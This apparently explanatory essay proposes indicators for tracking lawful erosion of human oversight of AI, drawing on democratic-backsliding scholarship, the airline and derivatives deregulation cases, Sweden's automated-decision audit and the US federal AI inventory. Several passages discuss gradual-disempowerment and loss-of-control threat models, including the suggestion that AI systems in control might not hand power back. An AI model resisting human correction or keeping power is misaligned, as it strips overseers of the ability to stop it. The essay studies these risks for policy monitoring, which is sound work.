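# Indicators for tracking the lawful erosion of human oversight of AI

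## What lawful erosion of oversight is, and what an indicator of it must show

Human oversight of AI is people's ability, through institutions, to see what AI systems do, question it, correct it and stop it. Legislatures, courts, regulators and the staff of ordinary offices each hold some of that ability, and they can lose it without anyone breaking a rule. Lawful erosion is a lasting decline in human oversight caused by valid laws, budgets, court rulings or administrative decisions. How to measure such a decline while people can still reverse it is a new question, with no settled answer at the end of 2026.

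In an invented case, a benefits agency employs 400 caseworkers to decide claims and buys an AI system that recommends a decision on each one. Two years later the legislature passes a tighter budget and the agency lets 250 caseworkers go, which leaves the others about three minutes per claim. When the agency renews the supplier's contract, it accepts a clause that treats the system's design as a trade secret, which procurement law allows. A court then holds that a refused claimant has no right to the reasoning behind the recommendation. Finally the agency shuts down its old claims software to save money, and the last people who knew how to run it retire. Under the statute, a human official still decides every claim, but nobody at the agency can explain a refusal, and the agency would have no other way to pay anyone if the system failed.

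### The parts of oversight

Those steps took away different parts of oversight. Oversight needs the legal authority to demand answers and give orders. It needs information about what the system does and why, and skilled people who can understand that information. It needs people to have a real say in decisions, which takes time and a willingness to disagree as well as a signature. It also needs the power to stop or replace the system. The budget cut removed skilled people and most of the human say, the contract removed information, the ruling removed some legal authority, and the shutdown removed the alternative.

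*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar list from the study of individual workplaces. In its account, people oversee a system by monitoring it and intervening when they see a risk. Monitoring works if the overseers have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention works if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if the action is feasible within the available time and cost. One example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a clinical safety officer watches for patterns of error across many patients, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool. Spotting a pattern achieves little if nobody at the hospital has the authority to suspend the tool. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible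 for harm they lack the means to prevent.

For tracking erosion, it is better to treat oversight as an ability than as an activity. This is closer to the definition in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025), where oversight is the "capacity to monitor, interpret, and intervene". A regulator that has never ordered a company to withdraw a system may still be able to do so, and it may lose that ability in a year when it would not have used it anyway.

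Lawful erosion does not include a six-month hiring freeze, because the freeze is not lasting. It also excludes an agency's illegal hiding of its records, which the courts can already address. A law that abolishes a form nobody reads is excluded too, because it takes away no ability to oversee AI, though telling such a law from a harmful one requires separate criteria.

### Why a legal decline is hard to notice

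Most people whose job is to warn of problems look for breaches. A court needs a claim that someone broke the law, and an auditor compares conduct with the rules in force. Neither would find a breach in the benefits agency, because the rules changed along with the conduct.

Scholars of constitutional law studied this problem earlier. In *How to Lose Your Constitutional Democracy*, Huq and Ginsburg (2018) distinguish a democracy's sudden collapse from constitutional retrogression, a slow, simultaneous decline in competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law. In Hungary, a standard case, the government consolidated power through laws that all passed through proper parliamentary procedure, and anyone who objected to a single step could look "excessive or histrionic" (*Can democracy survive*, University of Chicago Magazine). Haggard and Kaufman (2021), who studied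 sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, also count the incremental pace among the causes of backsliding because it divides and disorients the opposition.

The analogy with democratic backsliding is limited, because backsliding usually involves a ruler who wants more power, so an opponent can point to a motive. Oversight of AI can shrink without any such person. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. A company that keeps a human manager in every decision loses ground to a competitor that does not. No single event marks the end of this process either. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American policy research organisation RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux suggests that thousands or millions of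 reasonable acts of delegation could leave no human really deciding anything, and that the change might feel like a relief. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where people might notice the loss only after they had ceded their authority.

A very large legal change can leave the abilities that matter intact, while a line in an appropriations bill can remove one, so an indicator cannot rely on the size of a change. Huq and Ginsburg test their definition of retrogression on the New Deal, which transformed American federal government in the 1930s and which some critics still regard as a constitutional catastrophe. They decide that it was not retrogression because it did not block partisan competition, narrow the franchise or bring notable losses of speech rights.

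Huq and Ginsburg also hold that decay of this kind is visible only in the system as a whole. They cite Scheppele (2013), *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate: Why Governance Checklists Do Not Work*, for a similar argument. The benefits agency would do well on a checklist because it has a statute, a human decision-maker, a contract and a court that hears appeals.

One of Huq and Ginsburg's footnotes raises a more basic objection to using indicators at all. They reject the idea that a concept must be quantifiable to be useful. The word "heap" is useful even though nobody can say how many grains of wheat make one. That seems right, and it means that no number will settle whether oversight has declined enough to count as erosion. But measurement is still useful for tracking a series of small losses.

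### Where the measurement question comes from

The call to measure this kind of decline owes most to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They suspect the larger reason is that these systems have never been able to run without people. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate them and to avoid enraging them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and the paper cites them as an example of what happens when that dependence weakens.

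If AI takes over the work, dependence on people weakens in every system at once. The deliberate controls weaken too, because fewer officials remain who might question an order or use their discretion. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when a company spends some of its profits from automation on lobbying for more automation. At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they cannot regain that influence. This can happen simply because companies and governments follow their incentives, even if no AI system seeks power.

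The early steps of this argument are easier to accept than the last ones, which rest on reasoning and historical analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technical progress and leave out the society the technology has to fit into. The objection concerns how far and how fast the decline would go, which is a reason to measure it. If societies do push back, the figures should show the decline stalling.

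Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each of the three systems. Some of these metrics fit lawful erosion of oversight better than others, because the subject is narrower than the one they address.

| System | What Kulveit and colleagues would track | Difficulty for tracking oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; the scale of unsupervised AI spending; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Someone must first define AI's share of output, and observers will differ on who "primarily" made a decision |
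| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people, rather than AI, created; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture spreads; tests of models' ability to persuade and to influence emotions | Only a distant link to whether an institution can check an AI system |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes | Closest to oversight, but the last item requires knowing what would have happened without the votes |

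They also want early-warning indicators for feedback loops between the systems. The list is a research agenda that names quantities but gives no method for collecting them, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against. They leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie.

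Fifteen months later, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) still found that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. Their April RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, proposed metrics that count who is able to settle a decision. Politicians have meanwhile made promises that would need such metrics. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. One of the guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The announcement contains no measure for checking whether they still can in 2028 or 2030. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion, which may include one.

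### What makes an indicator good

An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly in the same way and treat as a sign of something they cannot measure directly. Whether they should trust it depends on five properties: validity, reliability, comparability over time, early warning and resistance to manipulation.

A valid indicator changes when oversight changes, and because of that change. The complexity of legislation is a doubtful indicator, since a statute can grow longer by giving citizens new rights of appeal. The override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that human reviewers reject, has a similar weakness. It falls when reviewers stop paying attention, but also when the system gets better.

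An indicator is reliable if two people who measure the same thing get the same number. A count of filled posts at a regulator does well on this test, while an estimate of how many corporate decisions AI "primarily" made does badly.

Indicators of lawful erosion are especially hard to compare over time. Any long series of figures can have a series break, a change in definitions or reporting rules that makes the figures before and after it not comparable. Such breaks are usually bookkeeping accidents, but a statute that narrows a regulator's powers may also narrow what agencies have to report, so the data can fail in the year they are needed. The end of a series is therefore worth recording, along with the legal change that caused it.

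An indicator gives early warning if it changes while there is still time to respond. It resists manipulation if an organisation cannot improve the figure without improving the oversight. If a law requires human sign-off on every decision, the sign-off rate will be close to 100 percent however carefully the reviewers check. In a seeded-error test, an examiner slips known wrong recommendations into the reviewers' work and counts how many they catch. This test is harder to pass by signing off without checking, at least while the reviewers don't know which cases are the test.

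The sign-off example shows why written rules and actual practice need to be treated separately. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases from active conflicts in which officers spent as little as twenty seconds approving an AI targeting system's output, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. A count of procedures that involve a human would have included these cases. Written rules still matter, because a reviewer with no legal power to refuse is in a worse position than one who can refuse but tends not to. But a series based only on statutes would show no change in the role of the benefits agency's human decision-maker.

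Indicators also need to count inputs and results separately. Inputs are what an institution has to work with, such as staff and legal powers, and results are what it achieves, such as errors caught and systems stopped. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, specifically how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a sound standard of success but difficult to use as an indicator, because nobody observes the harm that would have occurred without oversight, and a fall in the number of errors caught can mean either that there are fewer errors or that oversight is missing more of them.

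Inputs mislead in the other direction, because more people in the process does not always mean more oversight. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human overseers can add errors and biases of their own. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that some commentators want the law to remove people from certain decisions altogether because they think human involvement creates more problems than benefits. Green made a less drastic argument in 2022, quoted in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), that people cannot perform the oversight policies ask of them, so those policies legitimize faulty tools, and that the main check should move from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency that followed Green's advice might replace fifty reviewers with a small audit office that can withdraw a bad system. Its headcount would fall, but its oversight might well improve. A drop in an input figure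 is therefore a reason to check the results before calling the change erosion.

### Reversibility and the time left to act

Reversibility is whether people could restore a lost power of oversight, and how much time, money and effort that would take. It is separate from the size of the loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for the extreme case, treating disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A legislature can repeal a bad reporting exemption in one session, but it cannot restore twenty years of lost experience to a workforce by passing a law.

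In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss might become irreversible. AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing the systems from every structure that depends on them might be too disruptive. The first is still hypothetical, but the other two already apply to the benefits agency. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the third to the problem of switching off the power grid. A society is free to do so, but it depends on the grid too much.

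Little is known about how close any real institution is to such a point. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulates institutions whose human capacity shrinks as they delegate more, until rebuilding it costs more than they would rationally pay. The simulated institutions reach that threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with safeguards that let people contest decisions. These timelines depend on Sahoo's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about any actual government. A model by Acemoglu and colleagues, as summarized by MIT, also has a tipping point. In that model, very accurate AI discourages people from learning for themselves, and shared knowledge needs their continued learning to survive. Both models make a threshold plausible, but neither establishes where it is.

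An indicator is useful only if it moves before reversal becomes impractical, and the condition is simple enough to write down. Let *D* be the time from the start of a decline until published figures show it, *R* the time that restoring the lost ability takes, and *L* the time from the start of the decline until restoration is no longer practical. The indicator helps only if

*D* + *R* < *L*.

Suppose the benefits agency starts losing experienced caseworkers today and the last of them will leave in five years, after which nobody can train replacements. *L* is then five years. An annual survey needs three readings to tell a real decline from ordinary variation, and its results come out a year late, so *D* is four years. Recruiting and training take another two years, for a total of six, so the warning comes a year too late. Quarterly staff counts would give three readings within nine months.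 With a three-month publication delay, *D* would fall to one year, leaving two years to spare.

Inputs such as staffing are worth counting despite their faults because they change first. Staff leave before errors accumulate, and proof of harm comes later still. The first large group of wrongly refused claimants might not win in court until year six, when the caseworkers who could have caught the mistakes would already be gone.

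## Telling erosion from ordinary deregulation

Early-warning figures such as staff counts also change for ordinary political reasons. A government may repeal a rule or spend less on enforcing it, and voters may have elected it to do so. An indicator that counted every repeal as erosion would mostly measure how much its compilers disagreed with the government.

### The case for deregulation

Supporters of deregulation have several arguments that do not involve escaping oversight. Complying with rules costs money, and small firms may pay more relative to their size. Some rules do not work. Simeon Djankov and colleagues concluded in 2002 that strict rules on starting a business brought no visible social benefit and mainly served politicians and officials. Rules can also protect the companies they restrain. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes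 to American limits on cotton dust after paying to comply, presumably because the same expense kept newcomers out. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss review arguments of this kind and think many rest on weak evidence.

Critics of regulation also object to duplication. Bankers who already answer to a banking supervisor see little point in a second agency regulating the same product. Other critics stress innovation, since a rule written for today's products may forbid later ones. Deregulation also has a democratic justification, because a parliament that could add rules but never remove them would leave voters governed by whoever legislated first. The European Commission's Omnibus proposals, including the Digital Omnibus that amended the EU AI Act in 2026, belong to this tradition of deregulation.

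None of these arguments requires a government to give up its ability to find out what companies do or to act when something goes wrong. But a single bill can both cut a pointless cost and remove that ability.

### Counting rules and their strictness

Political scientists who study policy dismantling, the cutting or weakening of policies, have tried to measure it without taking sides. In *Neglected Faces of Europeanization*, Knill, Tosun and Bauer (2009) check whether a government has a policy in some field, how many instruments it uses, and how strictly it sets each one. Abolishing a pollution law counts as dismantling, and so does keeping the law but raising the emissions it permits. Replacing a government order with a market-based instrument counts as substitution rather than dismantling. Knill and his co-authors expect governments to change settings more readily than whole policies, because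 a government can loosen a limit without reopening the argument about whether to have one.

Later work developed this into a measure of density and intensity, which *Regulation and its Metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) compares with other methods. Density is the number of things a government regulates and the number of instruments it uses. Intensity at first meant how strict those instruments were and how many people or firms they covered. Bauer and Knill then added "formal intensity", meaning the staff, money and procedures behind a rule, because a government can dismantle a policy in practice while leaving its text unchanged. With this addition, the measure would reflect the benefits agency's missing caseworkers.

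Simple counts of regulatory text would not distinguish the erosion of human oversight from ordinary deregulation. Researchers have measured regulation by the number of pages in the US Federal Register, although a single sentence can impose a total ban. The RegData project counts words that create obligations, such as "shall" and "must".

Even the better measures do not distinguish oversight from other kinds of regulation. If one city stops setting taxi fares and another stops inspecting taxis' brakes, these measures count each as dropping one regulation, although only the second city has lost a way of finding dangerous taxis.

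Some reductions happen without any decision. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this policy drift, where a rule's wording stays the same but changing circumstances weaken its effect. Radaelli and Rangoni give the example of a social benefit that a government never adjusts for inflation. An AI law that applied only above a fixed amount of computing power would drift if developers learned to build equally capable systems with less.

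Political talk is also a poor guide to whether laws will be dismantled. Gravey (2016) studied EU environmental laws that policymakers had marked for dismantling and found that dismantling was the least common outcome.

### Procedure, motive and capture

Constitutional scholars ask what a change does to the system that makes and corrects policy. Huq and Ginsburg define the democracy they want to protect by its procedures, so a government can widen inequality or withdraw social services without causing retrogression. They took the word "retrogression" from American voting-rights law, where courts asked whether a new election rule left minority voters worse off than the old one. The test is modest because it compares a change with what existed before, not with an ideal.

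Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, also considers motive. Autocratic legalism is a leader's use of an electoral mandate and valid laws to remove the checks on their own power. Its first sign is a sustained attack on the institutions that provide those checks. The motive behind a single measure can be hard to judge. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary added judges to the constitutional court, which gave the governing party control of it, but the government also gave the court many more cases to hear, which was a respectable reason to add judges. Lowering the judicial retirement age looked like a staffing matter, but it opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies.

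A test that required proof of such a motive would miss unintended declines in AI oversight. Motive is also easy to overrate as evidence. Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as a consistent shift of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action. Proving capture requires an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, a policy shift away from that interest, and industry action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

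Few claims of capture meet this standard. Historians often quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the regulator to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer made a prediction. They also describe "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. This is closer to what people fear about AI, and the same standard of proof applies. An analyst who calls a repeal erosion because AI companies welcomed it has shown only that they benefited.

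Environmental law takes a stricter approach. Under the non-regression principle, which France added to its environmental code in 2016, a government may change or replace its laws but may not lower the level of protection already achieved. Applied to AI, the principle would prevent a legislature from accepting slightly less oversight in return for something it valued more, and voters may reasonably want that choice. The principle is therefore more useful for checking whether a change reduces oversight than for banning every reduction.

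### Five questions to ask of any change

These bodies of work suggest a short list of questions to ask about a new law, budget, ruling or administrative decision.

1. Does it reduce what the public or regulators can see?
2. Does it remove a means of correcting a mistake?
3. Does anything replace the lost safeguard?
4. Was the process open?
5. Could a later government undo the change, and how fast?

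The questions about seeing and correcting determine whether the change affects oversight. If people can still find out as much as before and correct mistakes, the change is ordinary deregulation, even if it is a bad idea. If they cannot, the answers to the other questions help show how serious the loss is. A replacement safeguard counts only if it has staff and funding.

Openness is the weakest evidence on the list, because a legislature can debate a harmful law in public for a year and still pass it. But a rushed or closed process gives people less chance to notice what a bill removes. A process can also follow the rules and still be closed. Orbán's government, for example, changed the rules of parliament so that opposition members could not speak on the floor or propose amendments to government bills.

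A later government can also undo less as time passes. Scheppele estimates that governments of this kind take a little over a decade to stop pretending to be democratic, and some countries, such as Ecuador, have reversed course before then.

### Airlines in 1978

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US federal agency, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Critics thought the Board protected the airlines. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their broad discretion in favour of the people they were supposed to regulate. Carpenter and Moss consider the Board the American case that comes closest to proven capture, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove.

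The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* phased these controls out. According to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, new entrants no longer had to show that the public needed their service, though they still had to be fit to provide it. The Board closed on 31 December 1984. Federal regulation of passenger safety and pilot certification continued (Library of Congress, 2022).

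Passengers could see the fare for themselves and, on routes with more than one airline, choose another if it was too high, but they could not inspect an engine. Congress therefore declared that the Airline Deregulation Act should cause "no diminution" of the existing safety standard, and it required the Secretary of Transportation to report every January on how deregulation was affecting safety. The report was in effect an indicator written into law. It had to cover both results (accidents and violations) and inputs (the staff needed for enforcement and the adequacy of the rules). The Secretary then had to take whatever steps would maintain the standard.

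The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act on the Level of Air Safety* (1980) was due in January 1980 and reached Congress in May. It found that commuter airlines' accident rates in 1979 were similar to those of the previous four years, despite rapid growth in traffic. One year of data could not settle whether deregulation had affected safety. In 1986, after a mid-air collision over Los Angeles, the Heritage Foundation was still asking in *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* whether deregulation had led airlines to cut corners. By then the country had eight years of experience with deregulation and still had a safety regulator that could act on the answer.

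Congress deregulated the airlines through an open process. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by 11 votes to 2 in October 1977, after eighteen drafting sessions over three months (Ascik, *Airline Deregulation*, 1978). The Airline Deregulation Act became law a year later. It explicitly replaced one lost protection with a ten-year guarantee of air service to every city already listed on an airline's certificate.

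The Act does less well on reversibility. After 1984 a government that wanted to control fares again would have had to rebuild an agency. The Act also barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services, so no state could legislate against a service problem that federal officials neglected. The loss of this means of correction was real but narrow, and on balance the Act was ordinary deregulation. The ability to detect and stop dangerous flying survived, and the clause that makes safety the highest priority was still in the U.S. Code's *§ 40101. Policy* in July 2026.

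### Derivatives in 2000

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or an interest rate. Over-the-counter derivatives are made privately between two parties instead of being traded on an exchange. Many are swaps, in which the parties agree to exchange payments. Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1974 to oversee derivatives trading. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, a Congressional Research Service report, calls the 2000 law the most significant change to the governing statute in 25 years.

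Supporters of the *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* had a serious case. An earlier House version listed its aims as legal certainty, more competition and less systemic risk (the danger that one failure spreads through the financial system). Traders feared that a court might void a swap for breaking the rules on futures, so the final Act kept such contracts enforceable. Its exclusion for bank swaps left out contracts on listed farm products and generally covered only deals between institutions or wealthy investors.

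The *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, however, fails the tests of seeing and correcting, which the airline law mostly passed. It provided that the CFTC "shall not exercise regulatory authority" over the swaps that banks offered under this exclusion, so the agency could not demand records or order a dangerous practice to stop. A program that counted the word "shall" would have recorded this clause as one more rule. The Act also overrode state laws against gambling and bucket shops (firms that take bets on prices without trading anything), though general fraud laws still applied. Another part of the final bill, *HR 5660*, amended the securities laws. An April 2010 draft of the *Wall Street Transparency and Accountability* bill shows the effect, since it proposed to repeal the "prohibition on regulation of security-based swap agreements".

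When Congress exempted swaps by statute in 2000, daily practice changed little, because the CFTC had exempted most of them under its own rules since 1993. But the agency could no longer withdraw the exemption, and a count of enforcement actions would have missed that loss of power.

Bank supervision remained as a safeguard, but Congress created no substitute record of who owed what to whom. It ordered a study, due within a year, of whether to allow swaps with ordinary customers. This was much less than the yearly safety report it had required for airlines. The process was only partly open. Committees worked on the House bill between May and September 2000, but Congress passed the final text in December as part of a large spending law.

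Congress reversed much of the change with the *Wall Street Transparency and Accountability Act of 2010*, which brought swaps under regulation and provided for repositories of swap data. The reversal came less than two years after the height of the 2008 financial crisis, but almost ten years after the original Act. Most of that delay came before the crisis, which was the warning that led Congress to act.

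Economists still dispute how much the 2000 Act contributed to that crisis. Answering the five questions does not require settling that dispute, and an analyst could have answered most of them from the text of the bill in December 2000.

### Whether "erosion" is a partisan label

Political parties may disagree about whether a change is erosion or reform. It is somewhat reassuring that the questions distinguish between the two Acts even though Democratic presidents signed both and both were promoted as making markets freer. Scheppele's cases also include governments on both the left and the right, such as Hugo Chávez's in Venezuela and Orbán's in Hungary.

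The questions still call for judgement, since two people may disagree about whether a yearly audit replaces a daily inspection. A sensible precaution is to publish each answer with its reasons and have people of opposing politics score the same law separately. If their answers about seeing and correcting differ widely, the list is unreliable and needs rewriting. Scorers should also record gains in oversight and examine laws that add regulation, because a new secrecy rule can hide as much as a repeal can.

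Scoring cannot settle every disagreement, because someone who thinks human oversight of AI does more harm than good may accept that it has declined and welcome the decline.

### When harmless steps add up

Judging each change separately creates a more serious problem. Suppose a legislature stops requiring advance approval of AI systems in public agencies because inspectors can check them afterwards. Three years later it cuts the inspectors because agencies have to report incidents anyway. Then it exempts most agencies from reporting because they have reported so few incidents. The legislature can point to a replacement safeguard for each of the first two changes and can say of the third that the reports provided little information, but after all three changes nobody is checking the systems.

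To judge the system as a whole, as Huq and Ginsburg do, scorers need to record what each verdict relied on. If the verdict on a law relied on inspectors and the legislature later cuts them, the scorer reopens that verdict. Scorers also need to compare the whole system at regular intervals with how it stood on a fixed starting date, since drift produces no new law to score.

Judging changes cumulatively carries the opposite risk of making every small change look like part of a decline. Huq and Ginsburg guard against this by counting a decline only when elections, civil rights and the rule of law all suffer substantially, and they think it rare for two to collapse without the third. This safeguard does not transfer well to AI oversight, where losing a single part, such as the power to stop a system, can be enough to count as a decline.

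## The share of government decisions that are automated

Measuring how a government has changed since a fixed date requires data from that date. One possible measure is the share of official decisions that are fully automated, meaning that a computer issues them without any person handling the case. This share is easy to define, but few governments seem to have measured it.

### Sweden's count

The best count comes from the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), which reports that thirteen agencies made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Computers issued 121 million of them, or 82 percent, without a caseworker. The agencies used ordinary software that applies fixed rules, not AI, and the oldest of these automated processes date from the 1970s.

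Parental benefit is a typical case. The full Swedish-language report, Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), describes how software checks a parent's insurance status and income, and whether another benefit already covers the same period. If the application passes every check, the system grants it. If it fails one, the case goes to a caseworker, who either decides it or fixes the problem and returns it to the system. A person makes every full or partial refusal.

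Agencies automated 13 processes before 2000 and 97 in the following two decades. The fully automated share of parental benefit decisions rose from 28 percent in 2014, the first year of automation, to 56 percent in 2019. For personal income tax returns, the share rose only from 86.9 percent in 2015 to 89.7 percent in 2019.

The auditors approved of much of this. People received decisions faster, administrative costs did not rise, and treatment became more equal because every case went through the same automatic checks. The auditors even advised the Transport Agency to consider automating more of its decisions on learner's permits. But they criticized caseworkers for doing too little to examine cases with a high risk of fraud or error, and agencies for seldom checking whether their automated decisions had been correct. Some cases also lacked a clear, readable record of how the system had handled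 the application.

A high share of automated decisions is therefore no evidence of AI and only weak evidence of lost oversight. A parent loses very little when a computer approves their claim in three days, and caseworkers who no longer approve routine claims may have more time for doubtful ones. The Swedish agencies could have corrected their main weakness, the lack of follow-up, without lowering the automated share. It would help to also publish the percentage of automated decisions that someone checks afterwards.

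A count of automated decisions can also miss important uses of AI. Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to flag people for fraud investigations. It suspended the model after the data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The model would not have raised the automated share, because choosing whom to investigate is not a decision on a claim.

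The 82 percent is also a rough estimate, because agencies do not normally add up their decisions and had to estimate the total for the auditors. It covers only agencies that already had some automated decisions, so the share for the whole government is probably lower. One of the fourteen agencies that the auditors identified did not answer. The same 121 million automated decisions make up 88 percent of the total if only processes with some automation are counted. Riksrevisionen also gives an average automation rate of 69 percent across all 112 processes, which is lower because a small process evidently counts as much as a large one. The auditors had also hoped to compare automation with ten years of staffing and cost figures, but they discarded the agencies' answers as too uncertain.

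Nobody seems to have repeated the count for the Swedish government as a whole, so no trend can be measured yet. The social insurance inspectorate published a report on automation and AI in 2026 (Försäkringskassan, *Svar på ISF-rapport*, 2026), but that covers only one branch of government. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, still seems to divide the work much as it did in 2019. Automated processes mainly decide cases that meet every condition, and staff take the complex ones (Försäkringskassan, *När välfärden blir digital*, 2026).

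### The US inventory

US federal agencies must list their AI "use cases", meaning particular applications of AI, and the government has published the figures for several years. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the 2025 total at 3,611. The list cannot show what share of decisions AI makes or influences, because each application counts once however many people it affects. A chatbot that summarises documents counts the same as a tool that scores immigrants on how likely they are to abscond. The list also includes plans, pilots and retired uses, and it leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

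Even the growth rate is uncertain. Government Executive reports a rise of 105 percent from a 2024 total of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130.

Part of the rise came from new reporting rather than new AI. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 after it started to include research and development projects it had previously left out. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that, according to a NASA spokeswoman, the agency's actual use had not changed much. Excluding NASA from both years reduces the rise from 69 percent to about 51 percent. NASA's entries also made science the most common category of federal AI use, which might be mistaken for a change in the government's priorities.

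#### A change of definition

The more serious break in the series concerns the uses that affect people most. In 2024, under President Biden, agencies had to flag AI that affected rights or safety if it served to "control or significantly influence" outcomes. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the inventory's rules, replaced this category with high-impact AI. A use now qualifies only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, health or access to government services. The new category may therefore leave out AI tools that the old one covered, such as those that shape an official's view without being a main ground for the decision.

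The number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, while their share of the inventory fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. Neither comparison is sound, because the definition of a flagged use changed between the two years and NASA's research projects enlarged the inventory.

Brookings made a better comparison by matching more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both inventories. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the flag and 32 lost it. Eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 gained one. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them tools that help FBI field offices sort through threats. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

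These figures allow a rough correction for the change in rules. Among the matched uses, agencies flagged 207 under the old rule and 183 under the new one, about 12 percent fewer. If that ratio held across the inventory, agencies would have flagged about 500 uses in 2025 under the old rule, instead of 445. With NASA left out of both years, the flagged share would be about 16 percent in 2025, compared with nearly 17 percent in 2024, so most of the apparent fall disappears. This is only an estimate, because new uses may differ from old ones and some tools may have changed along with their labels. OMB could have avoided the need for it by asking agencies to apply both definitions to the same uses for one year.

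The new definition is also hard to apply consistently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency ICE treated uses as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked similar uses as high-impact. Two Justice Department offices gave opposite labels to what looks like the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. Agencies labeled 110 uses "presumed high-impact but determined not". Counting all of them as high-impact would raise the share from 12.3 to 15.4 percent. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

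In August 2026 the government's personnel office published its own interpretation of "principal basis" for hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by the office's director, Kupor (2026), advises that AI is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion. A signature is not enough, and if officials in practice simply ratify the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the count depend on how carefully people review. Relying on careful review may be optimistic, given that *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an Agriculture Department official thinks staff cuts have made keeping a human in the loop "untenable".

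#### Labels and the April deadline

When a system is labeled high-impact, the agency must test it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal, among other things. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about these safeguards. An agency may test a system and never fill in the form, so an outsider could not tell whether the safeguards were missing or only unreported.

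OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency could also avoid the requirement by relabelling a system as not high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system and the Department of Energy for its two deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses and either retired four others or moved them back to a stage where the rules do not apply. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

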